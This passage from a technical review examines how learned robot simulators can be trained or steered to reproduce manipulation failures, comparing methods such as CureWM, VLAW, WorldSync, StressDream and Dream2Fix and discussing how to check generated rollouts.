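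Xu and colleagues keep both the successful and the failed replays. Comparing a weak grip that still holds the cup with a weaker one that drops it shows roughly how strong the grip must be. They then fine-tune the simulator on both kinds of replay, mixed with its original training data.

The replays need to be run because many alterations are harmless. For LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks, 27 demonstrations gave 810 different replays, and only 242 failed. In the test set, even at their strongest, the alterations caused failure in only 158 of 336 replays (47 per cent), whereas MiraBench assumes that altered commands always fail.

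### Why lower optimism isn't enough

Most of the tests use Cosmos Policy, which gives each predicted situation a value, V. Optimism is the share of failing action sequences with a value above 0.5. The false-positive rate is the share of successful replays with a value of 0.5 or less, so it counts false alarms. The value gap compares each failing sequence with the successful original:

value gap = average of [V(x, a⁺) − V(x, a⁻)]

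Here x is the situation the two sequences share, a⁺ is the successful sequence and a⁻ is the failing one. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would score 0.5.

The value gap and AUROC measure success–failure discrimination, or how well a model tells successes from failures. Lowering all of a model's values by 0.3 would reduce its optimism and raise its false-positive rate, but it would not improve discrimination, so both measures would stay the same.

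The table compares CureWM with a baseline trained for the same number of steps on the official data alone. CureWM's counterfactual replays came only from LIBERO-Goal, so the other three sets test whether the improvement transfers to other tasks.

| Task set | Training | Optimism (%) | Value gap | AUROC | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | Baseline | 79.5 | 0.003 | 0.495 | 31.0 |
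| LIBERO-Goal | CureWM | 30.2 | 0.282 | 0.743 | 38.0 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Baseline | 64.0 | −0.011 | 0.522 | 36.3 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | CureWM | 47.7 | 0.081 | 0.629 | 35.0 |
| LIBERO-Object | Baseline | 53.8 | 0.004 | 0.466 | 57.4 |
| LIBERO-Object | CureWM | 37.4 | 0.086 | 0.587 | 59.4 |
| LIBERO-10 | Baseline | 2.5 | −0.001 | 0.483 | 99.1 |
| LIBERO-10 | CureWM | 2.5 | 0.003 | 0.493 | 99.4 |

On LIBERO-10, both models score almost perfectly on optimism, because they give a success-like value to only 9 of 359 failures. CureWM does so because it rates nearly everything low. It also gives a failure-like value to 329 of 331 successes, and its AUROC is at chance.

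A likely reason is that Cosmos Policy's training target for the value of a successful attempt shrinks by about 1 per cent for each step that remains, so it is below 0.5 when the end is more than about 69 steps away. LIBERO-10 consists of long tasks, so a low value there may mean only that the robot still has a lot to do. Some of the false alarms on the other sets may have the same cause.

The improvement on LIBERO-Goal is real, but the table shows the best of four CureWM models. The other three had optimism of 38 to 43 per cent on the same 484 failures. Only 53 of those failures come from demonstrations completely absent from the official training data. Optimism on these 53 fell from 28 to 11 per cent, which is encouraging, but they come from just three demonstrations.

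A model could also score well by recognising the alteration instead of predicting its outcome. This seems to have happened to some extent with tilted wrists. AUROC rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but the false-positive rate also rose, from 35 to 68 per cent, as if the model had learned that a tilted wrist usually leads to failure. To check for this, Xu and colleagues compared successes and failures that had the same alteration at the same strength. The average AUROC across 21 such groups rose from 0.54 to 0.71, so recognising the alteration can't explain the whole gain.

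They also trained the model on replays that left out one kind of alteration at a time, then tested it on the missing kind. Without weak-grip replays, optimism on two groups of weak-grip failures still fell, from 81 and 60 per cent to between 19 and 45 per cent. Without wrist tilts, optimism on tilt failures fell from 83 to 75 per cent in one group but rose from 58 to 70 per cent in the other. Engineers should therefore include every kind of failure they care about in the training replays.

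### Altered demonstrations or the policy's own failures?

A simulator can also learn from a policy's own failures instead of counterfactual ones, since they show the mistakes the policy really makes. To compare the two sources, Xu and colleagues ran the released policy 8,000 times on LIBERO-Goal and got 238 failures. They then trained one model on 140 of these and another on 140 counterfactual failures, with the same number from each task. Both models also trained on the same 580 successful replays, for 7,500 steps each.

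| Training data | Optimism (%) | Average value, failures | Average value, successes | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official data only | 79.3 | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With 140 policy failures | 66.9 | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With 140 counterfactual failures | 46.9 | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The policy failures lowered the values of successes almost as much as those of failures, whereas the counterfactual failures lowered mainly the values of failures, as a useful repair should.

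But this test favours the model trained on counterfactual failures, because the 484 test failures come from the same kinds of alteration. The other model trained on 580 altered replays that had all succeeded, so it may have learned that altered commands are harmless. The comparison therefore shows only that training on counterfactual failures is better for predicting more counterfactual failures. The two models could rank differently on new failures by the policy itself, which the comparison didn't test.

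The successful replays seem to help too. Two models trained without them had optimism of 43 and 49 per cent, compared with 30 to 43 per cent for the four full CureWM models. Replacing these replays with successful replays of other demonstrations gave 45 and 60 per cent. The benefit is uncertain because the lowest figures without the original replays are close to the highest for the full models.

The evidence for checking each replay's outcome is better. When Xu and colleagues labelled every replay a failure, optimism on the training failures fell to 10 per cent, lower than CureWM's 17 per cent. But on the held-out failures, optimism was 58 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for CureWM, and the value gap was 0.103, compared with 0.282. The model had learned to give low values to altered commands in general, including those that worked.

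*WorldGuide* describes a way to pair successes with failures from existing attempts, which takes less work than repeating demonstrations. For each stretch of a successful attempt, a program looks for failed attempts at the same task that started to go wrong at about the same time. It picks the one whose image features are most similar and trains the simulator on the two together. However, the starting situations match only approximately. If the cup in the failed attempt was also nearer the edge of the table, the simulator could learn to link the failure to the cup's position instead of the grip.

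### Repairing a simulator for a real arm

CureWM also worked on a real robot arm, a Franka Research 3 picking up and placing a cup. The simulator was Ctrl-World, which generates video but has no value output. Xu and colleagues recorded 40 demonstrations and ran 140 altered versions of them, of which 107 failed. They kept some runs for testing and trained the simulator on 90 failures, 24 successful replays and 31 unaltered successes. The baseline trained for the same length of time on only the 31 unaltered successes.

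To score a generated video, a program compares its final images with recordings of a real success and a real failure:

s(a) = distance to the failure − distance to the success

A positive score means that the video is closer to the success. The baseline's videos scored positive for 27 of 30 failing action sequences, compared with 10 for CureWM and 12 for a second CureWM model. After the 24 successful replays were added to its training data, the baseline still scored positive on all 15 sequences in the first half of the test. CureWM's improvement therefore probably came from training on failures, although it still had far more recordings to learn from.

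Three people who were not authors also judged videos from the first half of the test, without knowing which model had made each one. The videos came from CureWM and from the simulator before either kind of further training.

| Model | Success according to the distance score | Success according to most raters |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 13 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| CureWM | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The raters, who didn't judge the baseline, saw fewer false successes than the automatic score found, both before and after the repair. A video can evidently be closer to a recorded success without looking like one, perhaps because the arm ends up in a similar place. The score changes in the right direction, but its percentages don't measure how often a false success is visible.

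The cup test also has a weakness that the LIBERO test avoids. A simulator could do well by recognising the type of alteration, without predicting whether a particular grip would hold, because only wrist tilts produced successful replays. In the second half of the test, every tilt succeeded and every other alteration failed.

Transfer was poor. Before the second half of the test, three of the four models failed an image-quality check, and all four needed more training on new demonstrations. A repair for the cup task also didn't help with picking up a coloured cube. Failures recorded on the cube task helped only slightly.

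### When better predictions make the robot worse

Cosmos Policy is a simulator and a policy in one network. Training it on failed attempts teaches it to predict their results, but also to produce the commands in those attempts unless engineers prevent this.

Xu and colleagues found signs of this on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks. They trained the model on counterfactual replays of grasping, then tested how well it opened drawers and closed double doors. The AUROC in the table measures how well the model detected failures in separate drawer and door attempts.

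| Training | AUROC | Drawers opened | Doors closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.634 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Grasping replays, 5,000 steps | 0.674 | 17 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Grasping replays, 20,000 steps | 0.677 | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Drawer and door replays added, 5,000 steps | 0.839 | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Grasping replays without imitation of failed actions, 5,000 steps | 0.662 | 20 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

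The short training on grasping replays made the robot clearly worse at both tasks and barely improved its failure detection. Longer training restored most of the lost performance. Adding replays of drawers and doors improved detection much more, which again suggests that the failures need to come from the tasks in question.

*FACT* (2026) addresses the same conflict. It trains a world-action model to predict future video and task progress from the commands that the robot carried out, including those in failed attempts. It also uses what Xu and colleagues call failure-aware masking, which is meant to let the network learn what a failed action leads to without learning to imitate it.

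The last row of the table gives results for a simple version of this idea, though not for FACT itself. Masking failed actions, which means leaving them out of the imitation part of the training, restored door closing completely but drawer opening only slightly, so imitating failed actions is probably one cause of the damage but not the only one. Masking also reduced the value gap from 0.067 to 0.031 on RoboCasa but made little difference on LIBERO (0.282 without masking, 0.258 with it).

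On LIBERO, CureWM's average task success was 96.6 per cent, almost the same as the baseline's 96.8, so the harm isn't inevitable. But the better predictions didn't improve control. Xu and colleagues also let the model generate several candidate actions and choose the one with the highest value, but found no clear benefit. Engineers can avoid the problem by keeping the simulator and the policy in separate networks, as Ctrl-World does.

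### Improving the simulator and the policy in turn

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) use separate networks for the policy (π0.5) and the simulator (Ctrl-World). The policy first attempts five real tasks 50 times each: stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping marks off a whiteboard, scooping snacks and drawing a circle. The simulator then trains on all 250 attempts, including the failures, together with DROID. The policy generates 500 rollouts per task in the improved simulator, and a vision-language model picks out the successes. The policy trains on these and on its real successes, and the cycle repeats.

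The policy itself never trains on the failures. Their only purpose is to stop the simulator from showing false successes.

To test the simulator, Guo and colleagues replayed the commands from 50 short clips in which the robot touched an object. The robot had succeeded in 30 of these clips and failed in 20. A simulator fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations wrongly showed success in 11 of the 20 failures. After training on the policy's attempts as well, it made this error in only one. The number of successes it wrongly showed as failures rose from two to four out of 30. This is a large improvement for a small amount of data, although the paper doesn't say whether the test clips were kept out of the training data.

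The starting policy succeeded in 46 per cent of real attempts. At that rate, if the error rates for clips also held for whole attempts, roughly 41 per cent of the apparent successes in the first simulator would be false, compared with about 6 per cent in the second.

| Method | Real success before (%) | After one round (%) | After two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on real successes only | 46.0 | 64.8 | 75.2 |
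| VLAW | 46.0 | 74.4 | 86.8 |

Each result in the table comes from 250 attempts, so VLAW's final lead of 11.6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Generated successes clearly helped. It is less clear how much of the gain depended on training the simulator on failures, because Guo and colleagues didn't train a policy in the simulator trained only on expert demonstrations.

Adding the policy's failures to the training data doesn't always work. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tried it with Ctrl-World and a different policy on a simulated task, rotating an object with a QR code. Success fell from 59 to 46 per cent after one round and to 14 per cent after two. The generated rollouts for this and another task showed distorted arms, grippers that disappeared, and a cup that rose and emptied, although the same commands left it standing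 in the physics simulator. This is one result on one task, so it doesn't refute VLAW.

### Training on actions that experts don't take

Chen and colleagues suspected that simulators go wrong on off-expert actions whether or not those actions cause a failure. Their test, WorldEcho, has 1,750 action sequences for 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Some sequences come from expert demonstrations. Others are slightly altered demonstrations, expert commands applied to a different starting position, actions chosen by a policy, or samples from the robot's full range of movement. Running each sequence in a physics simulator shows what should happen.

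The test first checks whether the generated video is usable, for example whether the arm stays in one piece. It then estimates the gripper's path and compares it with the correct one. All six simulators that had trained only on expert demonstrations made larger errors on off-expert actions.

WorldEcho measures the gripper's movement, not what happens to the object, so a simulator could get a perfect score while showing a cup being lifted when it should have slipped.

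The proposed remedy, WorldSync, adds off-expert sequences from the physics simulator to the training data. It also adds two training objectives. In one, a small extra network learns to estimate the grippers' movement from the video model's internal features, which pushes those features to represent the movement. This network is removed after training.

The other objective uses pairs of recordings that start from the same image but have different commands, A and B. Video models of this type learn to turn random noise ε into a clean video x by predicting the difference ε − x. Chen and colleagues give the model the same noise for both recordings, so that only the commands differ. If its predictions are v_A and v_B, the noise cancels out of the correct difference between them:

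(ε − x_A) − (ε − x_B) = x_B − x_A

The additional penalty is the squared error in that difference:

L = ‖(v_A − v_B) − (x_B − x_A)‖²

A model that ignores the commands makes the same prediction for A and B, so v_A − v_B is zero and the penalty remains ‖x_B − x_A‖². The model can reduce the penalty only by using the commands.

Ordinary training on the same two recordings would also penalise this mistake, but with less emphasis. Let e_A and e_B be the model's errors on the two videos. The ordinary penalty is

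‖e_A‖² + ‖e_B‖² = ½‖e_A + e_B‖² + ½‖e_A − e_B‖²

and the new objective adds more weight to the last term. A badly drawn table that looks the same in both videos adds nothing to it, whereas a cup that should rise in one and stay put in the other does. This partly addresses the problem that the cup takes up so little of the image. The arm's movement also differs between the videos, though, and it usually covers many more pixels than the cup.

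On ten of the tasks, the average path error, which combines position and rotation, was 0.031 metres with expert data alone. Adding off-expert data reduced it to 0.020, and the two objectives together reduced it to 0.014. The off-expert data also helped all six other simulators. With this data, Cosmos-Predict2.5 followed paths more accurately than WorldSync on the full test, although more of its videos failed the visual checks. Engineers who can't change a simulator's training objective can therefore get much of the benefit from the data.

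Chen and colleagues also used WorldSync to improve policies, with a procedure based on VLAW. After failing to reproduce VLAW, they added a check that the arm in each generated video follows the commands. They compared WorldSync with a Ctrl-World model first trained on expert demonstrations. In each round of the simulated test, both models then received 30 new attempts by the policy, including failures.

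| Task | Rounds | Before (%) | With Ctrl-World (%) | With WorldSync (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emptying a bin (simulated) | 2 | 52 | 57 | 65 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 48 | 56 | 68 |
| Packing a box | 1 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Moving bread from a toaster | 1 | 76 | 84 | 96 |
| Putting pens in a holder | 1 | 72 | 64 | 88 |

Each real result comes from only 25 attempts, so the differences on single tasks mean little. Across the four real tasks, the robot succeeded in 59 of 100 attempts before training, 61 after training with Ctrl-World and 78 after training with WorldSync. The gap of 17 between the two simulators is probably not due to chance. But they also differ in their underlying video model and training objectives, so off-expert data may not explain the whole gap. The comparison is still the best evidence here that a simulator which follows a wider range of actions produces better policies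 on real robots.

### What a failure costs to record

The number of attempts needed to record a failure depends heavily on how good the policy is.

| Source of failures | Attempts | Failures | Attempts per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered demonstrations, LIBERO-Goal (simulated) | 810 | 242 | 3.3 |
| Policy's own attempts, LIBERO-Goal (simulated) | 8,000 | 238 | 34 |
| Altered demonstrations, real cup task | 140 | 107 | 1.3 |
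| Policy's own attempts, VLAW's first round (real) | 250 | About 135 | 1.9 |

When a policy still fails often, its own attempts are the better source of failures. Collecting one failure took about two attempts in VLAW's first round and would have taken about four in the second, when the policy was better. The successful attempts can be used directly to train the policy. Adding the policy's attempts to the training data of VLAW's simulator also cut the simulator's false successes from 11 out of 20 to one.

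Once the policy rarely fails, altered demonstrations require far fewer resources, about a tenth as many on LIBERO-Goal. They also have the best evidence for improving how well a simulator distinguishes success from failure, but only on failures of the same kind. Repeating old failures has almost no support, since it left optimism at 78 per cent. Off-expert actions from a physics simulator need no real attempts beyond a few demonstrations. They clearly help with arm movement, but no one has tested whether they also help a simulator predict slips on a real robot.

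These counts leave out some of the work. For altered demonstrations, someone has to record the originals and put the objects back in the same place before each replay, whereas a robot that plays on its own can run unattended for hours. Poor transfer between tasks adds more work. The cup task took 180 attempts, including the original demonstrations, and the cube task took another 112. At that rate, repairing a simulator for ten tasks would take between 1,000 and 2,000 real attempts.

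## Can failures be generated on demand?

Getting failures from an existing simulator, either by steering its videos towards a failure or by giving it commands that should cause one, would take less work than running real replays.

### Steering a video towards a failure

A robot that drops an open bag of coffee beans into a container from high up may or may not spill some. A learned simulator can represent both outcomes, but each run shows only one. If spills occur in 2 per cent of runs, the chance of seeing at least one in ten runs is only 18 per cent.

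StressDream, a method that Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026) published in June, searches for the spill. It works on diffusion models, which start from random noise. Once the starting image and the commands are fixed, the noise determines the whole video, so choosing the noise means choosing the outcome. The search has five steps:

1. An engineer describes the bad outcome in a question, such as whether coffee beans have spilled on the table.
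2. The simulator generates a video from random noise and the robot's commands.
3. A vision-language model answers the question about the video. The score is log p(yes) − log p(no), so it is −2.2 if the model gives "yes" a probability of 10 per cent and +2.2 at 90 per cent.
4. A program calculates which small changes to the video would raise the score (the gradient) and shifts the noise in that direction, while a constraint keeps the noise looking random.
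5. The simulator generates a new video from the new noise, and the cycle repeats, 10 times for robot arms and 20 times for driving. The program keeps the video with the highest score.

In step 4, Seo and colleagues apply the video's gradient directly to the noise. This shortcut avoids the exact calculation, which would trace the noise's effect through all 50 stages of video generation and need a lot of memory. They could try both methods on Ctrl-World, and only the shortcut raised the score, perhaps because rounding errors spoil the exact calculation.

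StressDream constrains the noise because a search can also raise the score with strange noise that produces a garbled video. Ctrl-World's noise consists of 57,600 numbers, each drawn from a bell curve around zero. The square root of the sum of their squares, called the noise's length, is almost always within two or three units of √57,600 = 240. A list of zeros has the highest probability density, but random sampling practically never produces anything like it. StressDream therefore penalises noise whose length moves away from 240, as well as noise with local patterns or an uneven mix of frequencies.

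Seo and colleagues first tested this on a simulated toy car whose steering reverses at random 20 per cent of the time. They could work out which of 5,000 action sequences might really end in the danger zone. StressDream detected most of these and rarely flagged safe ones, but without the constraint it flagged many safe sequences too.

### Does steering find real failures?

For driving, Seo and colleagues tested StressDream with Vista, a learned simulator that generates 2.5 seconds of video from a car's front camera. The tests covered 100 situations, such as a pedestrian about to cross, and 200 imminent collisions. The baseline generated one random video per StressDream step and kept the highest-scoring one. Steered videos matched the described event better, according to automatic judges not used in the steering. On five rare events, 20 steps of steering also beat the best of 40 random videos.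 Image quality fell slightly in the later steps.

The robot-arm test used Ctrl-World on six tasks, including stacking blocks, pouring coffee beans and moving an open bag of sweets. Ctrl-World generated videos from the commands in 100 failed attempts, and people judged whether the videos showed failure. Steering raised the share of videos showing failure from 54 to 94 per cent.

That is a large gain, but a simulator that always showed failure would score 100 per cent. When the researchers steered videos of successful attempts, some of those also turned into failures. They argue that these attempts may have been risky and succeeded by luck. This is plausible for an open bag, where the video doesn't show how full it is, but the rate of false alarms remains unknown. Measuring it would require repeating each flagged attempt on the robot many times.

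The false alarms matter because steering could produce failures after good and bad actions alike, which would reduce the model's optimism without helping it tell the two apart. Seo and colleagues show that steering produces a spill from an open bag of coffee but not from a closed bag or a bag of sticky sweets. This is reassuring, although the examples differ in the object rather than in the robot's commands. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven learned simulators on how and at which stage policies fail, and on which scene changes turn success into failure. It found substantial gaps.

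StressDream still needs recorded failures. Before steering Ctrl-World, the researchers fine-tuned it on 1,040 successful and failed attempts at the six tasks.

### Using steered failures to improve a policy

Seo and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 on 40 successful demonstrations per task. They replayed each demonstration's commands in the simulator while steering the video towards failure. A demonstration got a weight of 1 if its replay still succeeded and 0.1 if it failed. The weight set both how often training used the demonstration and how much it counted each time, so one whose replay failed should have had about a hundredth of the influence of one whose replay succeeded.

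This policy succeeded in 71 per cent of attempts, compared with 39 per cent for a policy that weighted all demonstrations equally. With 20 attempts at each of six tasks, that would be 85 successes out of 120 against 47, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But the policy trained only on real successes, and the generated failures only determined which ones it used. It may have learned to hold the bag lower, but it had no examples of what to do once the bag starts to tip. The experiment also didn't test a policy that relied on unsteered videos or a person's judgement to pick out the risky demonstrations, so steering may not have been necessary for the gain.

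### Spoiling a demonstration inside the simulator

*Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, March 2026) presents Dream2Fix, which changes the robot's commands instead of the noise. The method starts with successful real demonstrations and finds the moments when the gripper opens or closes. Around these moments, it delays the closing, weakens it, keeps the gripper open, or shifts the arm sideways. Ctrl-World then generates video from the altered commands. The researchers chose these four alterations partly because current simulators can reliably reproduce the resulting failures.

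Each video has to pass four automatic checks:

- A vision-language model compares it with the original success and judges whether the task failed and whether the images are badly distorted.
- An inverse dynamics model checks that the arm's visible movement matches the commands.
- Another network estimates the joint angles, so that a program can reject impossible or violent movements.
- A tracking program follows 100 points through the video to detect flickering and warping.

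The checks removed 41.9 per cent of the videos and left more than 120,000.

Nobody verified that these failures would really occur. Unlike Xu and colleagues, Li and colleagues did not run their altered commands. The vision-language model checks only what the video shows, and the other checks cover the arm's movement and the stability of the image.

Filtering can increase the share of false failures. Suppose that 30 of 100 weakened grips would really drop the cup. The simulator shows a drop in 24 of these and in 14 of the 70 that would hold. A filter that keeps only the videos that show a drop keeps 38, of which 14 are wrong, so the share of false failures rises from 14 to 37 per cent.

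Li and colleagues label each video with a correction that reverses the alteration. If they moved the arm two steps to the right, the correction is to move it two steps to the left. They then fine-tune Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, to name the failure and the correction. The correction score in the table runs from 0 to 1, with partial credit for answers that, for example, name the right kind of failure. The real videos show 100 attempts at 10 tasks.

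| Model | Correction score, generated videos | Correction score, real videos | Real outcomes judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before fine-tuning | 0.143 | 0.183 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.197 | 0.126 | 72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.179 | 0.374 | 98 |
| Dream2Fix | 0.813 | 0.472 | 82 |

The abstract presents the rise from 0.197 to 0.813 as a result of real-world experiments, but it was measured on generated videos. On real videos, Dream2Fix still gave the best corrections, though by a much smaller margin, and it judged outcomes less accurately than the same model before fine-tuning. The lower accuracy may not mean that fine-tuning made its judgment worse, since the test set seems to consist mostly of failures, and a model that called everything a failure would score well on it.

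On a real robot, Dream2Fix's corrections turned 46 per cent of failures from the test set into successes, compared with 36 per cent for Gemini's. On failures by OpenVLA, an existing policy, the rates were 40 and 30 per cent. If each rate covers 50 failures, Dream2Fix corrected 43 out of 100 and Gemini 33, a difference that could be due to chance. The robot seems to have repeated the attempt with edited commands, which is easier than recovering after a cup has already fallen over. A second attempt without any correction would have been a useful baseline, because it would sometimes succeed too.

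In FailureGen, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) transfer the robot's motion from a recording of a real failure to the scene of a successful recording. For example, a recording of a robot dropping a reel of electronic parts beside a bin can become a video of it dropping a different reel in a different place. They combined each of 27 failures with two scenes and generated two videos per combination, for a total of 108. They selected 75 that showed a failure, and people reviewed them. The motion comes from a real robot, but no robot performed it in the new scene.

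### Rare failures and failures the simulator never learned

Suppose engineers train a simulator on 10,000 recordings of a robot carrying ceramic mugs. The mug slips in only 50 of them, because the grip is too light. None shows a paper cup collapsing because the grip is too firm.

Seo and colleagues give a general formula for steering a generative model:

p_steered(video) ∝ p(video) × exp(C(video) / α)

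Here p is the simulator's original probability for a video, C is the score, and α controls how strongly the score counts. If slips have a probability of 0.005 and steering multiplies their weight by 200, the weights are 1.0 for slips and 0.995 for everything else, so about half of the videos show a slip. But if crushed cups have a probability of zero, steering can't produce them, because their weight stays zero. StressDream searches for a single high-scoring video instead of sampling from this distribution, but it has the same limit as long as the noise stays typical.

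A simulator that started out as a general video model may still have learned about crushed cups from internet footage, so engineers have to test what it can show. Seo and colleagues tested two versions of Vista, one trained on collisions and one not. Even when they steered the version without collision training towards collisions, its videos matched the collision description less well than random videos from the other version. In one example, the other car vanished instead of crashing.

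A steered video without a failure is hard to interpret. The failure may be physically impossible, as with beans spilling from a closed bag, or the world model may never have learned about it, as with Vista and collisions. StressDream treats both results as a sign that the action is safe. It concedes that its notion of plausibility "is limited to what the WM [world model] supports" and need not match physical plausibility, and it recommends training simulators on failures and rare outcomes.

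The policy could even get worse. Suppose a light grip drops one paper cup in 200 and a firm grip crushes one in 10. The steered videos show some of the drops, but they always show the firm grip succeeding. The light-grip demonstrations therefore lose their weight in training, and the policy learns to use the firm grip. Its failure rate rises from 0.5 to 10 per cent.

Dream2Fix would miss the crushed cup for a different reason. An engineer could add a command to squeeze harder, but the simulator would show the cup intact, and the vision-language model would reject the video because it shows no failure. FailureGen would need at least one recording of a crushed cup to start from. None of the three methods can estimate how many failure modes it has missed.

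### What a false failure costs

A simulator can also show failures that wouldn't happen, or show failures far too often. These errors do little harm if engineers keep only successful rollouts. In StressDream, though, a false failure removes nearly all the influence of a good demonstration, and in reinforcement learning it discourages a good action.

False failures may also last longer than false successes. When the simulator wrongly predicts that an action will succeed, the policy keeps repeating the action, and new recordings show the error. But a policy that has learned to avoid an action no longer produces recordings of it, so there is no new data to correct a false failure.

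Steering adds a further reason for caution, because it looks for the worst video and ignores how likely that video is. Seo and colleagues write the aim as choosing the action a for which the worst noise ε does the least damage:

a* = argmin_a max_ε C(video(ε, a))

Under this rule, a drop that happens once in 200 attempts counts as much as one that happens in half of them, provided the search finds both. This may be right for a robot carrying boiling water, but a robot sorting bricks would become needlessly slow if it avoided every movement that could go wrong.

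None of these experiments directly measures the harm from false failures. StressDream's policy succeeded far more often, so false failures evidently didn't outweigh the benefit, but the success rate wouldn't show whether the robot had become slower. In FailureGen, a failure detector trained on real recordings caught 28 of 36 real failures and raised a false alarm in 5 of 41 clean attempts. A detector also trained on the 75 generated videos caught 33 and raised no false alarms. This is encouraging for detectors, but Santhosh and colleagues used different training settings for the two and didn't train a policy.

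### Failures from a physics engine

A physics engine calculates what happens to the object, so a program can check whether an altered attempt fails under the engine's rules. *AHA* (2024) used this approach to train a model that explains failures, but the model's explanations stayed close to the categories of failure in its training data. *DenseReward* (2026) used 27,000 simulated episodes, including collisions, missed grasps, drops and recoveries, to train a model that scores a robot's progress.

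*FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) also checks the corrections. It shifts, turns or freezes the arm at one stage of a simulated task and keeps the attempt only if the task fails. It then sends the arm to the same wrong position, applies a correction and continues the task. It adds the correction to the dataset only if the task now succeeds. Dream2Fix has no equivalent of either check.

This produced 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections for picking up, pushing and stacking cubes. A vision-language model trained on them improved the average success of three existing policies by up to 22.6 per cent. But that test used the same physics simulator, so it doesn't show whether the corrections work on a real robot.

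The accuracy of the checks also depends on the engine's friction and contact settings, which are easier to get right for a cube than for a bag of coffee beans. For rigid objects, a physics engine is currently the safer source of failures because it can reject an altered attempt that would have worked. Learned simulators are more attractive for beans, towels and paper cups, but a real attempt may be the only reliable way to check the failures they generate.

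## How can a batch of generated rollouts be checked before training?

Suppose an engineer has generated 2,000 rollouts of a robot putting a cup on a shelf and wants to know whether to train a policy on them. The engineer has to compare the batch with what the real robot does, because a false success can look just like a real one on video.

For good failure coverage, a batch has to meet four requirements:

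- The failure modes that occur on the real robot also occur in the batch.
- They occur about as often as they do in reality.
- They follow the actions that really cause them.
- Where the robot could still save the attempt, some rollouts show how, with commands that would also work on the real robot.

A batch can meet the first two criteria and still be misleading. If the real robot drops the cup in 8 per cent of attempts, a simulator could match that rate by dropping it at random. Drops would then be as likely after a good grip as after a bad one, so reinforcement learning couldn't use them to learn which grips to avoid.

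How much each requirement matters also depends on the training method. An engineer who only wants examples of recoveries may include far more of them than occur in reality. One who keeps only successes doesn't need any slips in the batch, as long as the simulator shows slips when they would happen.

### What a high correlation can hide

Engineers often judge video models by how closely their videos resemble real ones. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) describes an early version of the WorldGym system and points out that the usual scores don't measure how a video responds to the robot's commands. The paper instead compares each generated video with a recording of the robot carrying out the same commands, and measures the error separately for the arm and the object. Separate measurements help because an error in something as small as a cup hardly changes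 the average for the whole frame.

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) warns that even accurate replays don't show that a simulator is suitable for testing policies. When a policy acts in the simulator, an error in the video can lead to further wrong commands, but this can't happen in a replay because the commands are fixed in advance.

Developers therefore often run several policies in the simulator and on the real robot, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of success rates. The following invented results have a perfect correlation of 1:

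| Policy | Real success (%) | Simulated success (%) | Real failures per 100 attempts | Simulated failures per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 85 | 60 | 15 |
| C | 60 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| D | 80 | 95 | 20 | 5 |

The simulated success rate is always 75 percentage points plus a quarter of the real one. The two rates correlate perfectly, because correlation ignores both the added constant and the scaling. But where the real robot would fail 200 times in 400 attempts, the simulator shows only 50 failures, so three quarters of them are missing.

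Another common measure, mean maximum rank violation, doesn't detect this either. For each policy, it finds the largest difference in real success between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. It then averages these differences over all policies. The simulator in the table ranks every policy correctly, so its score is zero, the best possible. *WorldEval* (2025), which draws on more than 1,000 real trials, uses both measures.

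Runway, a company that develops video models, does too. In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) ran eight policies in Runway's simulator, starting from images in RoboArena, a collection of real robot tests. People rated how much progress the robot made in 1,450 simulated rollouts, giving each about ten ratings. The policies' average scores correlated at 0.95 with the real ones, and the mean maximum rank violation was 0.033, or about 3 percentage points.

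This is good evidence that the simulator can rank policies, although with only eight policies the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about 0.74 to 0.99. Chen and colleagues say they tested ranking, not absolute success rates, and they don't compare the kinds of failure. A robotics company could reasonably use these results to decide which policies to try on hardware first, but the results don't show whether the rollouts contain the right failures for training.

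In early WorldGym results, Quevedo and colleagues found that their simulator ranked policies correctly but got their success rates wrong. It underestimated success for actions like those in its training data and overestimated it for unfamiliar ones. A policy that is still learning takes many unfamiliar actions, so the simulator would often overestimate its success.

A simulator can also underestimate good policies. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a comparison simulator's success rates for eight policies had a correlation of 0.91 with those in a physics simulator, but it underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. PrimeSim's own simulator had a correlation of 0.99, but it is much more useful to know that it came within 7 points for every policy.

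A correlation also depends on which policies the developers tested. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the video. Training in the simulator tends to produce such policies.

### The right success rate with the wrong failures

Comparing absolute success rates is better, but errors can cancel out. Suppose 50 of 100 real attempts succeed. If the simulator shows 15 of the failures as successes and 15 of the successes as failures, its success rate is still 50 per cent. The simulator could also match every success and failure but show the wrong type of failure, such as a collision where the real robot drops a cup.

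*WorldFailBench* tested how well seven simulators reproduce policy failures. Its largest comparison covers 20 simulated tasks for two-armed robots and five policies, with 50 attempts for each combination. A physics simulator supplied the reference results. People labelled each failure as a planning failure, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution failure, such as dropping the correct object.

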